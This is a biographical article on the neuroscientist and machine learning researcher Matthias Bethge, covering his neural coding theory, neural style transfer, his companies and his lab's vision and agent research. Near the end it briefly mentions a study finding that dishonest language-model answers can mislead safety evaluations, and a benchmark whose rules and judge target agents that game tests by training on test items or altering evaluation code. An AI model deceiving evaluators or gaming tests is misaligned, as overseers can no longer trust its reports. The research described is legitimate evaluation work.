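# Matthias Bethge: from physics and computational neuroscience to the Tübingen AI Center

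## From physics to the theory of neural coding, 1993 to 2010

Matthias Bethge, born in Wolfsburg in 1973, is a German computational neuroscientist and machine learning researcher. According to a profile by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, he holds a professorship in both fields at the University of Tübingen and directs the Tübingen AI Center. The university runs the center with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Bethge trained as a physicist, and in his early papers he studied mathematically how accurately one can estimate a quantity from a few nerve impulses.

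Computational neuroscience uses mathematical models and computer simulation to study how nervous systems process information. Much of it concerns the neural code, meaning what a nerve cell's electrical impulses (spikes) represent and how well another cell could decode them.

Population coding is the representation of a quantity, such as the angle of an edge, by the joint activity of many nerve cells. Each cell has a tuning curve, which gives its average firing rate for every value of the quantity. A cell rarely fires the same number of spikes when the same edge is shown twice, so a single cell's response is unreliable and the brain has to combine the responses of many.

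A convolutional network is an artificial neural network in which each layer applies its own set of learned filters at every position of an image. Bethge came to these networks fairly late. Among his papers in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, the first titles that mention them date from 2015.

### Göttingen and Bremen

Bethge studied physics and mathematics at the University of Göttingen from 1993 to 1998. For his diploma, he joined Theo Geisel's nonlinear dynamics group at the Max Planck Institute for fluid dynamics, now the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization. He wrote on neural coding with dynamic synapses, which are connections between nerve cells whose strength changes with recent use. He then moved to the University of Bremen to work with the theoretical physicist Klaus Pawelzik, with whom he and Geisel had already published. He received his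 doctorate from Bremen's department of physics and electrical engineering in October 2003.

Bethge's thesis, *Codes and Goals of Neuronal Representations* (2003), opens with a fable about a raven that outwits a giant. Bethge comments that giants are easy to trip because they gain their power by specializing, so a slight change in their situation makes them look foolish. He suggests defining intelligence by the size of an organism's ecological niche. The rest of the thesis is more technical. It starts from the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that sensory cells have adapted to represent the signals of their natural surroundings as efficiently as they can. If that is right, one should be able to write down the constraints on a nerve cell, calculate the best possible code and compare it with real cells. The result depends heavily on how one defines "best", and Bethge found a fault in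 the field's usual method of defining it.

### When Fisher information misleads

Theorists of population coding mostly measured accuracy by Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data depend on an unknown quantity. Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik (2002), in *Optimal Short-Term Population Coding*, examined what happens to this measure when decoding time is short. David Rotermund, a colleague in Bremen, did much of the heavy computation.

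Suppose that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1 and that a cell fires k spikes in a window of T seconds. In the standard model k follows a Poisson distribution with mean m(x), so the variance of the count equals its mean. Fisher information is the average squared slope, with respect to x, of the logarithm of the probability of the data. For Poisson counts that slope is m′(x)·(k/m(x) − 1), and averaging its square gives

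J(x) = m′(x)² / m(x).

J increases with the steepness of the tuning curve and decreases as the mean count, and the noise that comes with it, grows. The Cramér-Rao bound states that the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least 1/J(x). An estimator, or decoding rule, is unbiased if its answers average to the true x for every x.

If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the mean count is m(x) = R·T·x², where R is the maximum firing rate, then the slope is 2RTx and J is 4RT for every x. This parabola is a natural test case because Bethge proved that it minimizes the average of 1/J for a single Poisson cell whose rate can drop to zero. With R = 100 spikes per second and a window of one second, J is 400 and the bound is 0.0025. With a window of 10 milliseconds, J is 4 and the bound is 0.25. But always answering "one half", without using the cell's response, would give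 a mean squared error of only 1/12, about 0.083.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to unbiased estimators. Always answering one half is biased, because that answer is correct on average only when x is one half. The best decoder is also biased. It estimates x as the mean of all values compatible with the observed count, each weighted by its probability, so its estimates shift toward the middle when there is little evidence. Its error, the minimum mean squared error, never exceeds 1/12. For the parabolic cell at 10 milliseconds, the formula in the thesis gives an error of about 0.065.

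In this example 1/J greatly overestimates the error. It can also underestimate the error, which is a problem for anyone searching for the code with the highest Fisher information. J depends only on the local slope of the tuning curve, so making the curve rise and fall many times increases J. Bethge gives an example with two cells, in which the first has the parabola as its tuning curve and the second repeats a compressed parabola ω times across the interval. Together they have J = 4RT(ω² + 1). With ω = 10 and a window of 10 milliseconds, J is 404, which would make 10 milliseconds of two cells as good as a full second of the first cell alone. But the true error stays above 0.06 even as ω increases, because a spike from the second cell is compatible with ω separate stretches of the interval, and the first cell has fired too little to show which one is right. Bethge remarks that if Fisher information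 were a general measure of precision, two neurons would be enough for every coding problem.

Nobody expects to find a cell with the saw-shaped tuning curve, but the same thing happens with the bell-shaped curves that theorists normally use. For ten cells with evenly spaced bells and a maximum mean count of one spike each, the best standard deviation for the bells is 0.045 according to Fisher information and 0.11 when the error is calculated directly. For 100 cells the two values are 0.004 and 0.04, so the relative disagreement grows with more cells.

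Fisher information is a justified measure over long times. As spikes accumulate, the range of plausible values of x narrows to a bell curve with variance 1/J, and the best decoder's error approaches the average of 1/J. The steep, folded codes that have the highest Fisher information also take the longest to reach this limit, so maximizing Fisher information tends to select the codes for which the approximation is worst.

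Bethge recounts that a referee of the 2002 paper objected that the fault lay in choosing mean squared error as the measure. Bethge answered that if the smallest achievable average error exceeds the average of 1/J, no decoder can have an error equal to 1/J for every x, whichever measure one prefers. That settles the point for squared error. For readers who still took the word "information" at face value, Bethge's thesis includes a spoof called "Fritze information", named after a German tongue twister about a fisherman. It is the highest point of a probability density, and it too has a mathematical relation to real information in the limit of long times.

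In *Optimal short-term population coding*, Bethge and his coauthors looked for a replacement for Fisher-optimal codes under four simultaneous limits: the number of cells, the decoding time, the maximum firing rate and the average firing rate. Fisher information alone cannot determine the best code, because many very different sets of tuning curves maximize it. Comparing their minimum mean squared error favors flat tuning curves, where a cell fires near either its maximum or its minimum rate, with a steep edge between. When N cells represent an angle and each tuning curve has one peak, each edge takes up only 1/(2N) of the circle.

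When each cell fires at most one spike on average, the best width for the plateau is about half the circle, but the error hardly changes over a broad range around it. When Bethge limited energy use by capping the average rate at a twentieth of the maximum, for instance 10 spikes per second when the maximum is 200, a clear optimum appeared at narrow widths. On this account, some cells respond to only a small range of stimuli because spikes use energy, and efficient coding alone does not explain their selectivity.

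### A phase transition at three spikes

The preference for flat curves suggested a simpler question about one cell, which was whether its firing rate should vary smoothly with the signal, as most models assume, or whether the cell should act as a switch. In *Second order phase transition in neural rate coding* (2003), published in *Physical Review Letters*, Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik found that the answer depends on how many spikes the receiver has time to count.

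When the window is very short, the cell fires once or not at all, and the best tuning curve is a step, with no firing below a threshold and the maximum rate above it. For R = 100 and T = 10 milliseconds, the best threshold is about 0.60, and the error is 0.053, compared with 0.065 for the parabola. When the window is long, the parabola does better. The step can at best show which half of the interval contains x, so its error cannot fall below 1/48, or about 0.021, while the parabola's error keeps shrinking as the window lengthens. The best curve must therefore change from two-valued to graded at some intermediate window length.

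Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik located that point in a companion conference paper, *Binary Tuning is Optimal for Neural Rate Coding with High Temporal Resolution*. They replaced the sudden step with a ramp of adjustable width and expanded the error in powers of the width around zero. The first-order term vanishes. The second-order term is positive when the maximum mean count is small, so any ramp, however narrow, increases the error. The term falls as the count grows, and the lowest count at which it reaches zero, across ramps of different curvature, is 2.9857 spikes. Past that count a ramp reduces the error, and the optimal ramp widens as the count increases. Physicists call this a second-order phase transition, the same kind that occurs when heated iron loses its magnetism. For a cell with a maximum rate of 100 spikes per second, three spikes correspond to a window of about 30 milliseconds.

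The analytical result holds for one family of curves, since no available method could search all possible curves. Bethge tried several others numerically, including staircases with up to five levels and curves made of straight segments. For each, the switch to graded coding came at about three spikes, and no curve outperformed the step below 2.9. When he replaced the uniform distribution of x with various single-peaked ones, the critical count stayed between 2.5 and 2.9. The result depends more on the assumptions that the noise is Poisson and that the cell can fall completely silent.

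Even above the transition, the best code still partly resembles an on-off switch. At a maximum mean spike count of 100, the optimal cell spends a disproportionate share of its time at its lowest and highest firing rates. The title of a third paper by the same trio, *Optimal neural rate coding leads to bimodal firing rate distributions* (2003), describes this result.

Most experiments report smooth rather than binary tuning curves, as Bethge and his two coauthors conceded. They argued that the shape of a measured curve depends on the stimuli the experimenter chose, and that recordings under natural conditions looked more binary. Their best example was H1, a motion-sensitive neuron of the fly, whose responses become more binary as the light improves. A few favorable cells are not a test of the theory, and they called binary tuning a hypothesis. Their claim about time had better support, because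 people and animals classify images so quickly that each cell along the way can have fired only about once. A theory that assumes spikes are counted over a long period does not apply in that case.

### California and the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen

After his doctorate, Bethge worked in California from 2003 to 2005, at the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in Menlo Park and the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience at Berkeley, according to the short CV at vision-research.eu. Academic Tree, a database of scientific mentors and students, lists Bruno Olshausen as his postdoctoral mentor but places the mentorship at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. Bethge moved to that institute only after his time in California, and was a senior postdoctoral researcher there in 2005 and 2006.

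Olshausen was a natural choice because he and David Field had shown in 1996 that the most economical building blocks for small patches of natural photographs resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex, the patterns of light to which those cells respond. Bethge had illustrated in his thesis why such economy is possible. A screen of 1024 by 768 pixels with 256 shades of gray can display 2 to the power of 6,291,456 different images, but if 10,000 English words are enough to describe any natural scene, only about 2 to the power of 150,000 of them are natural. The statistics of natural images became a main theme of Bethge's work in Tübingen, alongside population coding.

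In 2006 Bethge received the first Bernstein Prize for Computational Neuroscience. The award funded an independent research group, which he led at the Max Planck Institute from 2007 to 2009, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* at vision-research.eu. During those years he became coordinator of Tübingen's Bernstein Center. In October 2009 the University of Tübingen appointed him Professor of Computational Neuroscience at its Werner Reichardt Centre for Integrative Neuroscience.

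Bethge continued to work on the argument about Fisher information after his move. In 2011 his group published *Reassessing optimal neural population codes with neurometric functions*, which examined optimal codes both for reconstructing a stimulus, as in 2002, and for telling two stimuli apart. In both tasks, the best tuning width and the best pattern of correlations between cells depended on the decoding time. Codes optimized for Fisher information were "severely suboptimal when only few spikes are available". By then, correlations had become a separate subject of research because of an experiment that Bethge's group had helped to carry out.

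### Decorrelated firing in the visual cortex

The models of 2002 and 2003 treat the noise of different cells as independent. This assumption matters because correlations limit how much noise averaging can remove. If n cells each have noise of variance v, and every pair has correlation c, the average of their responses has variance v·[c + (1 − c)/n]. The noise disappears as n grows if c = 0, but if c = 0.1, even an unlimited number of cells does no better than ten independent ones. Many laboratories had reported high correlations between neighboring cells of the cortex, which seemed reasonable because anatomists believed that neighbors were densely connected and shared much of their input.

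Ecker, Berens, Keliris and colleagues (2010) measured the correlations again in *Decorrelated neuronal firing in cortical microcircuits*, published in *Science* with Bethge as one of six authors. Alexander Ecker, the first author, was a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, and Andreas Tolias led the American side at Baylor College of Medicine. The team implanted permanent arrays of tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires that help separate the spikes of neighboring cells, in the primary visual cortex of macaques. This let them record from several nearby cells at once while the awake animals looked at images. Repeating a stimulus many times shows how much each cell's response varies when the image stays the same, and whether two cells vary together.

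Even neighboring cells that preferred similar orientations showed "virtually no correlated variability". The researchers saw two possible explanations: either neighbors share only a few percent of their inputs, or the circuit actively removes the correlations that shared input would cause. In the Max-Planck-Institut für biologische Kybernetik's press release *Keine stille Post im Gehirn* (2010), Ecker leaned toward the second. Tolias added that uncorrelated activity would simplify the next stage of processing, which would not have to remove the correlations, and that the brain could then manage with fewer cells. The recordings are much more direct evidence of low correlations than of active decorrelation, which one could test only by knowing the activity of the cells' inputs.

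The finding contradicted many earlier measurements, but later work has made it seem less likely that either side was wrong. In *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex* (2015), Schulz, Sahani and Carandini tested eleven possible influences on correlations in 22,705 pairs of cells from the primary visual cortex of cats. Correlations fell with the distance between two cells and with the difference in their tuning. They rose markedly with firing rate and also depended on the width of the cells' spikes. Laboratories that record from different cells, firing at different rates, should therefore expect different average correlations. The cats were anesthetized and Ecker's monkeys were awake, so the study cannot show directly why the 2010 values were so low.

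Correlations can also do harm when their average is low. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.01 between all pairs limits any number of cells to the precision of 100 independent ones. Shared noise is harmful when it resembles the change in activity that a real change in the stimulus would produce, because no decoder can then tell the two apart. In *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, Smith and Parker (2021) looked for such correlations in monkeys judging depth from the slightly different views of their two eyes. Within each of two areas, the primary visual cortex and the later visual area V4, cells with similar depth preferences shared more noise over periods of 20 to 30 milliseconds. Fluctuations in these correlations just before the animal detected the target were associated with changes in its accuracy.

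## Neural style transfer and Bethge's companies

Neural style transfer redraws one image, usually a photograph, in the visual style of another, usually a painting. Bethge developed it in 2015 with Leon Gatys, a doctoral student in Tübingen, and Alexander Ecker, the first author of the study of correlations in the monkey cortex. The three were working on a model of visual textures and had to make only one addition for it to imitate paintings. The method brought the group wide press coverage and led to Bethge's first company, DeepArt.

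### A model of texture

In vision science a texture is an image whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as gravel or tree bark. Béla Julesz conjectured that a sufficiently rich set of pixel statistics describes a texture completely. If so, one can produce a new sample of gravel by starting with random noise and adjusting it until its statistics match those of a gravel photograph. The hard part is choosing the statistics. In 2000 Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published a handcrafted set, computed from the outputs of filters that resemble cells early in the visual system. It worked for many textures but not for the full range found in nature.

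In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) replaced those filters with VGG-19, a freely available convolutional network already trained to recognize objects. They also replaced the handcrafted set of statistics with a single kind, the correlations between filter responses. These correlations describe how strongly two filters respond at the same places within one image, unlike the correlations in Ecker's recordings.

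Suppose that a layer has two filters and that the image has three positions. The responses form a table with one row per filter and one column per position:

F = [[1, 0, 2], [0, 3, 1]].

The Gram matrix G multiplies the responses of filters i and j at each position k and adds up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ.

For this table G₁₁ = 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, G₂₂ = 0 + 9 + 1 = 10 and G₁₂ = 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, so G = [[5, 2], [2, 10]]. Shuffling the three positions reorders the products without changing their sums, so G stays the same. Rearranging only the second filter's responses, to 3, 0, 1, would raise G₁₂ from 2 to 5. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where, which is why it suits textures.

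Some spatial structure survives because each filter responds to a patch of the image rather than to a single pixel. The patches are tiny in the lowest layer and grow from layer to layer. When Gatys and his coauthors matched the Gram matrices of the lowest layer alone, they got little more than noise. When they matched all layers up to the fourth of the network's five pooling stages, which shrink the image, they got textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. The same procedure failed with random filters, so training on objects was essential. Even with trained filters, the procedure had trouble with very regular structures such as brick walls, where exact spacing matters.

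In a further test, a simple linear classifier that received only the Gram matrix of the last pooling stage had the correct object among its top five guesses for 87.7% of test images, against 88.6% for the full network. This showed that the network needed little information about layout to recognize objects. Bethge's group later used style transfer to test which visual features such networks use.

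### From texture to style

The texture model turned a photograph of an ordinary scene into an image with the right colors and local detail in a scrambled arrangement. Imitating a painter requires the painting's texture and the photograph's arrangement. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, obtained the arrangement from the same network. An image reconstructed from the responses of a low layer matches the original almost pixel for pixel. A reconstruction from a higher layer keeps the objects in place, but the exact pixel values can differ.

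The algorithm begins by passing the photograph through the network and storing the responses P of one fairly high layer, the second in the network's fourth block. It then passes the painting through and stores the Gram matrices A of five layers, one from each block. The new image starts as white noise. It goes through the network too, which gives its own responses F and Gram matrices G. The content loss measures how far its responses are from the photograph's:

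L(content) = ½ Σᵢⱼ (Fᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)².

For a layer with N filters and M positions, the style loss measures how far its Gram matrix is from the painting's:

E = Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)² / (4N²M²).

L(style) is the average of E over the five layers, and the total to minimize is

L(total) = α·L(content) + β·L(style),

where α and β set the relative weight of photograph and painting. The table above shows how differently the two losses behave. If the new image has the same responses but with the first two positions swapped, the style loss is zero and the content loss is 10.

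The last step is gradient descent. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, calculates how a small change in any number that feeds into the loss would affect it. Instead of adjusting the network's weights, as in training, the algorithm keeps them fixed and changes the pixels of the new image a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the total loss. After many repetitions, the noise becomes a picture. Gatys and his coauthors demonstrated this with a photograph of the Neckar riverfront in Tübingen, which they rendered in the styles of Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky.

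The conference version, *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016), describes the algorithm as a combination of their texture model with an existing method for reconstructing images from a network's responses. Earlier texture-transfer programs had used simple features of the photograph, such as brightness and the direction of edges. The 2016 paper also compares content features from a low layer and the higher layer, using a painting by Lyonel Feininger. The painting's texture seemed to lie on top of the photograph when the features came from the low layer, whereas the higher layer let the edges and colors of the buildings change to suit the painting.

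The three also suggested that the human ability to create and enjoy art might stem from the brain representing how things look independently of what they are. Complex cells in the primary visual cortex already compute something like a correlation between the responses of simpler cells, and the brain would have such a representation if later visual areas did the same. The researchers had no measurements from brains or human observers to support this hypothesis, but their method lets experimenters vary content and appearance separately.

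### Limits, faster networks and later generators

Speed was the most obvious limit. An image of about 512 by 512 pixels could take up to an hour on a graphics processor of the time, because the whole optimization started again for every picture. The user also had little control and could not choose where a brush stroke should go. The main setting was the ratio of α to β. At 1 to 10,000 the photograph almost disappeared, and at 1 to 10 the painting had little effect.

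The method also had no information about meaning. Since the Gram matrix contains no layout, the style loss does not favor putting a painted sky in the photograph's sky rather than on a wall. Gatys and colleagues admitted that one cannot use the style of *The Starry Night* without getting shapes that resemble its stars. A painter's style may also lie in composition or choice of subject. They conceded that their test of success, whether the result "looks like" the painting, was neither precise nor universally accepted.

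Other researchers soon solved the problem of speed. In 2016 Justin Johnson, Alexandre Alahi and Fei-Fei Li trained a second network to carry out the transformation in a single pass, about a thousand times faster than the original procedure. The slow work moved into the training, but each network could apply only one style. *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network* (2017) removed that restriction by using one network to predict, from any painting, how to scale and shift the filter responses of another network, which then restyles the photograph in real time. After training on roughly 80,000 paintings, the method also worked on paintings outside that collection. The success of such simple adjustments is consistent with the 2015 texture paper, where matching only 1,024 average filter responses already gave interesting textures.

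Text-to-image generators became widely available in 2022 and then displaced style transfer for most users. They learn from very large collections of captioned images, so a user can describe both the scene and the style in words. They can also take account of what the objects are. Style transfer still has the advantage of needing only one example of a style, which can be a painting that no generator was trained on.

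### DeepArt

The press covered the paper within days. Fortune ran *Who drew this?* (Higginbotham, 2015), and ArtfixDaily's *Computer Algorithm Can Copy Artists' Styles* (2015) reported that the authors had submitted the work to *Nature Communications*. The peer-reviewed version appeared instead at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. According to Swiss Re, Altmetric, a company that tracks online attention to research, ranked the work among the ten most popular publications of 2015 in any discipline.

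On October 1, 2015, five weeks after the paper came out, its three authors opened the website deepart.io with Łukasz Kidziński and Michał Warchoł, who came from the technical university in Lausanne and the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. Visitors uploaded a photograph, chose or uploaded a style image, and received the combined picture, which was computed in the cloud. Bethge explained in Amazon Science's *Matthias Bethge, Amazon Scholar and self-proclaimed protopian* that the founders wanted to make the process accessible to a broad public. In early 2016 they set up the company as DeepArt UG. A UG is a German form of limited company that needs very little starting capital.

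DeepArt was free to use, but its slow algorithm offered a way to earn money. Hennigan (2016), in *Monetizing Impatience*, added the site to the case studies in a digital marketing course as an example of a business that profits from users' impatience.

The university had also tried to patent the invention. Its US patent application, *Method and Device for Image Synthesis* (Bethge and Gatys, 2018), claims priority from a German filing of July 31, 2015, almost four weeks before the paper appeared. The application's claims, which may be much broader than what a patent office grants, cover the use of any "summary statistic" of image features as the texture, with the Gram matrix as a special case. They also cover sharing the result on a social network and any physical object that carries such an image.

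The method reached its largest audience through a competitor, Prisma, an app from a Russian startup that appeared on the iPhone in June 2016. By the end of July it had nearly 17 million downloads, according to NVIDIA's *The Technology Behind the Viral Prisma Photo App* (2016), which identifies the Tübingen paper as the basis of the technology. Prisma's developers trained their own models on NVIDIA's processors. The original algorithm involves no such training, so they were probably using the faster kind of network.

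DeepArt's website went offline in or after August 2022. The company, by then based in Göttingen, closed through liquidation in 2023, according to *DeepArt*, its entry in the German startup directory Startbase. The entry lists at most ten employees.

### Layer7 AI and Maddox AI

Bethge's second company, Layer7 AI, has lasted longer than his first. He and his cofounders started it in mid-2018 as a spin-off from his research group. He told Amazon Science that its purpose was to place very good machine learning researchers as advisers to companies. It later concentrated on its own product, Maddox AI, which inspects manufactured parts for defects.

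Bethge, Ecker and the machine learning researcher Wieland Brendel were members of the founding team, according to *ML Engineering Manager (m/w/d)*, a job advertisement on the site of the regional research alliance Cyber Valley. The advertisement also mentions customers among the 30 companies then in Germany's main stock index. Peter Droege, a former Boston Consulting Group consultant, is a cofounder and the chief executive. By March 2023 the company was recruiting under the name Maddox AI GmbH (HNHiring, 2023).

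Many factories still employ people to look for scratches, dents and similar faults. Conventional inspection software applies fixed rules, such as counting any dark spot above a certain size as a defect. Engineers have to adjust these rules when the lighting or the color of the part changes. With Maddox AI, the factory's own quality staff mark defects in example images and train a model on them without writing code. To handle a new color or different lighting, they add images of good parts under those conditions and retrain the model.

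In an interview for fineeng.eu's *Maddox AI*, Droege argued that competing products use similar kinds of network and that consistent labels matter more. Defects are rare in mass production, so the software searches existing images for regions that resemble defects the staff have already marked. It can also generate artificial examples of very rare faults. Droege said that, as a result, the system wrongly rejects fewer good parts than rule-based software and many other AI products, but gave no figures. The company also builds camera systems, and customers of its full-service offer pay only if the project reaches agreed targets.

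Droege also said the company was growing in 2025 despite a weak manufacturing sector and planned a major sales effort for 2026. In February 2026 Wiley Industry News (2026) listed Maddox AI as an active company in Tübingen. By then its software connected to standard factory control systems and mapped where on a part defects occur most often.

### Amazon and Black Forest Labs

Bethge also worked for Amazon as an Amazon Scholar, a part-time position for academics. He probably began in 2018 or 2019. Amazon had been doing research in Tübingen since 2018, according to Amazon Science's *Computer vision researcher Thomas Brox enjoys university and industry roles* (2020), and Bethge had been a Scholar for more than a year when he gave an undated interview that seems to date from about 2020. The interview includes a message he posted in July 2020 and places the founding of ELLIS, a European network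 of machine learning researchers that dates from 2018, about two years earlier. He had probably left Amazon by 2025, since The Org's *Matthias Bethge* describes the position in the past tense and a 2025 profile, Falling Walls' *Matthias Bethge*, does not mention it.

At Amazon he helped build the AWS Lablet, a small research unit, with Bernhard Schölkopf, Thomas Brox, Peter Gehler and Yasser Jadidi. It mainly aimed to advance unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, and to give machines as general an understanding of objects as possible. Bethge told Amazon Science that universities mostly lack the resources to develop marketable products and bear the risk, and that the company offered his doctoral students interesting jobs outside academia.

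He has a looser connection with Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes FLUX, one of the best-known image generators. Bethge Lab, his research group in Tübingen, once wrote on its website that it would "spin off and collaborate with startups", and gave Maddox AI and Black Forest Labs as examples. The wording does not make clear which company was a spin-off and which a collaborator. Another version of the text, *AI sciencepreneurship and startups*, lists Maddox AI, Vara and Aleph Alpha, but not Black Forest Labs.

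The founders' careers suggest that Black Forest Labs was a collaborator. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser came to it from Stability AI, as they recount in a16z's *The Researcher to Founder Journey, and the Power of Open Models* (2024). Another cofounder, Axel Sauer, took a doctorate in Tübingen, but with Andreas Geiger, who leads a different group at the Tübingen AI Center, according to the center's interview *Meet our Alumnus*. In November 2026, Bethge Lab's home page described the group as academic and non-profit and no longer mentioned startups. The AI Center, however, has links to newer startups such as Ontic Labs and Feyer, the University of Tübingen (2026) reported.

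## The Bethge Lab: research, students and collaborators

When Bethge became a professor in 2009, his group worked mainly on nerve cells and the statistics of natural images. It later spent about a decade comparing how people and neural networks recognize objects. By 2026 its main subject was language model agents, systems in which a language model plans, uses tools and acts over many steps.

Bethge Lab's *About Us* page, last updated in December 2024, describes collaboration within the group as "the default, not the exception". The lab gets far more applications than it has positions. Its doctoral students come mainly through the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS doctoral program. Postdocs apply through an online form, and the lab reviews applications every month. In 2026 the lab was also recruiting research engineers.

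In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done most of the work, and senior researchers are listed last. Bethge is usually listed near the end, so the papers below are largely the work of his students and postdocs.

### Texture and shape

With the 2015 texture model, a simple classifier could identify objects almost as well from texture statistics alone, an early hint that networks recognize objects in an unusual way. Wieland Brendel, then a researcher in the group, pursued this with Bethge in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019). Their network examined patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and added up the evidence, ignoring where each patch was in the image. It still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled photographs.

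Texture can therefore be enough, but an ordinary network might still rely on shape. Robert Geirhos, a doctoral student whom Bethge supervised jointly with the Tübingen vision scientist Felix Wichmann, led an experiment to test this. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch, Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated the share that matched the shape.

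The share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The four networks also did worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain hardly any texture. This suggests that the gap is not only a product of style transfer, which relies on a VGG network and might therefore exaggerate the textures such networks respond to.

To find out whether the training images were responsible, the team rendered the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and kept the labels, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images matched the shape in 81% of cases. Its architecture was unchanged, so the original preference for texture came largely from the training images. The team trained another ResNet-50 on stylized and ordinary images together, and then on ordinary ones alone.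 Its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 76.1% to 76.7%, and it was also a better basis for locating objects in a scene.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) shifted networks toward shape without repainting the training images. They used simpler changes, such as blur, color distortion and less aggressive cropping.

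### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), with Geirhos, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Claudio Michaelis as joint first authors, treated texture bias as one case of a general problem. It defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world.

One of their examples is a network that other researchers had trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on new scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly poorly on scans from elsewhere. Radiology staff had placed a small metal token on each patient, and the network could identify the hospital from it. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital alone was a good predictor of the diagnosis. The usual test set could not reveal this, because researchers normally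 split one collection at random into training and test images, and the token is equally informative in both.

Geirhos and his coauthors concluded that researchers should routinely test networks on data that differ systematically from the training data. They also warned against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. But whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers intended. For example, a rule based on texture is a good solution if the task is to sort fabrics.

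### How far the gap has narrowed

A year later Geirhos led a much larger comparison, *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), again with Bethge, Wichmann and Brendel. It covered 52 models and 17 sets of altered images, including blurred, noisy and stylized ones. Ninety people supplied 85,120 answers. The best models, many of them trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets.

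Equal accuracy does not mean that people and models fail on the same images, so the researchers also measured error consistency. Suppose that two observers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, the consistency is

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

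A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. By this measure, a substantial gap between people and models remained in 2021. People made errors similar to those of other people, and most models made errors similar to those of other models.

The shape gap has since closed for some systems. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that a very large image classifier had a shape share of 87%. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) turned image generators into classifiers by checking which label best helped the generator reconstruct an image. Google's Imagen reached 99%, slightly above people, and the generators' errors resembled human errors more closely than those of earlier models. Models that combine vision with language were less consistent. Gavrikov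 and colleagues tested a range of them in 2024 and could move the shape share from 49% to 72% just by rewording the prompt.

### From images to agents

In the group's other vision research, Matthias Kümmerer led the work on human attention, beginning with DeepGaze, which predicts where people will look in a photograph. Bethge Lab's *Posts* also describes "digital twins", networks that imitate the responses of cells in the retina or visual cortex closely enough for researchers to experiment on the networks instead.

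Models trained on much of the internet made the group's approach to testing harder to apply. Testing for shortcuts requires data unlike the training data, which is hard to find for a model that has already processed billions of images. The papers Bethge lists under *Open-ended model evaluation & benchmarking* address this problem. One, led by Vishaal Udandarao, traced these models' apparent ability to recognize unfamiliar concepts to how often those concepts occurred in the training data. Another, by Ameya Prabhu and colleagues, deals with the growing amount of computation needed to test every new model on ever larger collections of examples.

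The same page of posts lists proving theorems, automating scientific discovery and forecasting events as the first aims for language model agents. In *AlgoTune*, which Ori Press led and presented at NeurIPS 2025, language models made numerical programs moderately faster but found no new algorithms. Bethge was also one of many coauthors of a 2025 *Nature* paper, led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz in Munich, on Centaur, a language model adapted to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. He coauthored another 2025 study, led by Alexander Panfilov, which found that dishonest answers from language models can mislead safety evaluations.

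### PostTrainBench

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how well agents can do this work without human help. Ben Rank and Hardik Bhatnagar were equal first authors, Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen was the last author, and Bethge was the sixth of seven. The institute's *Teaching AI to Improve AI* credits Rank and Andriushchenko with the benchmark.

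In each run, an agent gets one base model, one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single NVIDIA H100 processor. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested method. A full evaluation covers all 28 combinations of four base models, each with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests. The tests cover competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), calling software functions (BFCL), creative writing and health advice. The rules forbid training on test questions, changing the evaluation code and submitting a different model. Another language model checks each run for violations, and a flagged run gets only the score of the original base model.

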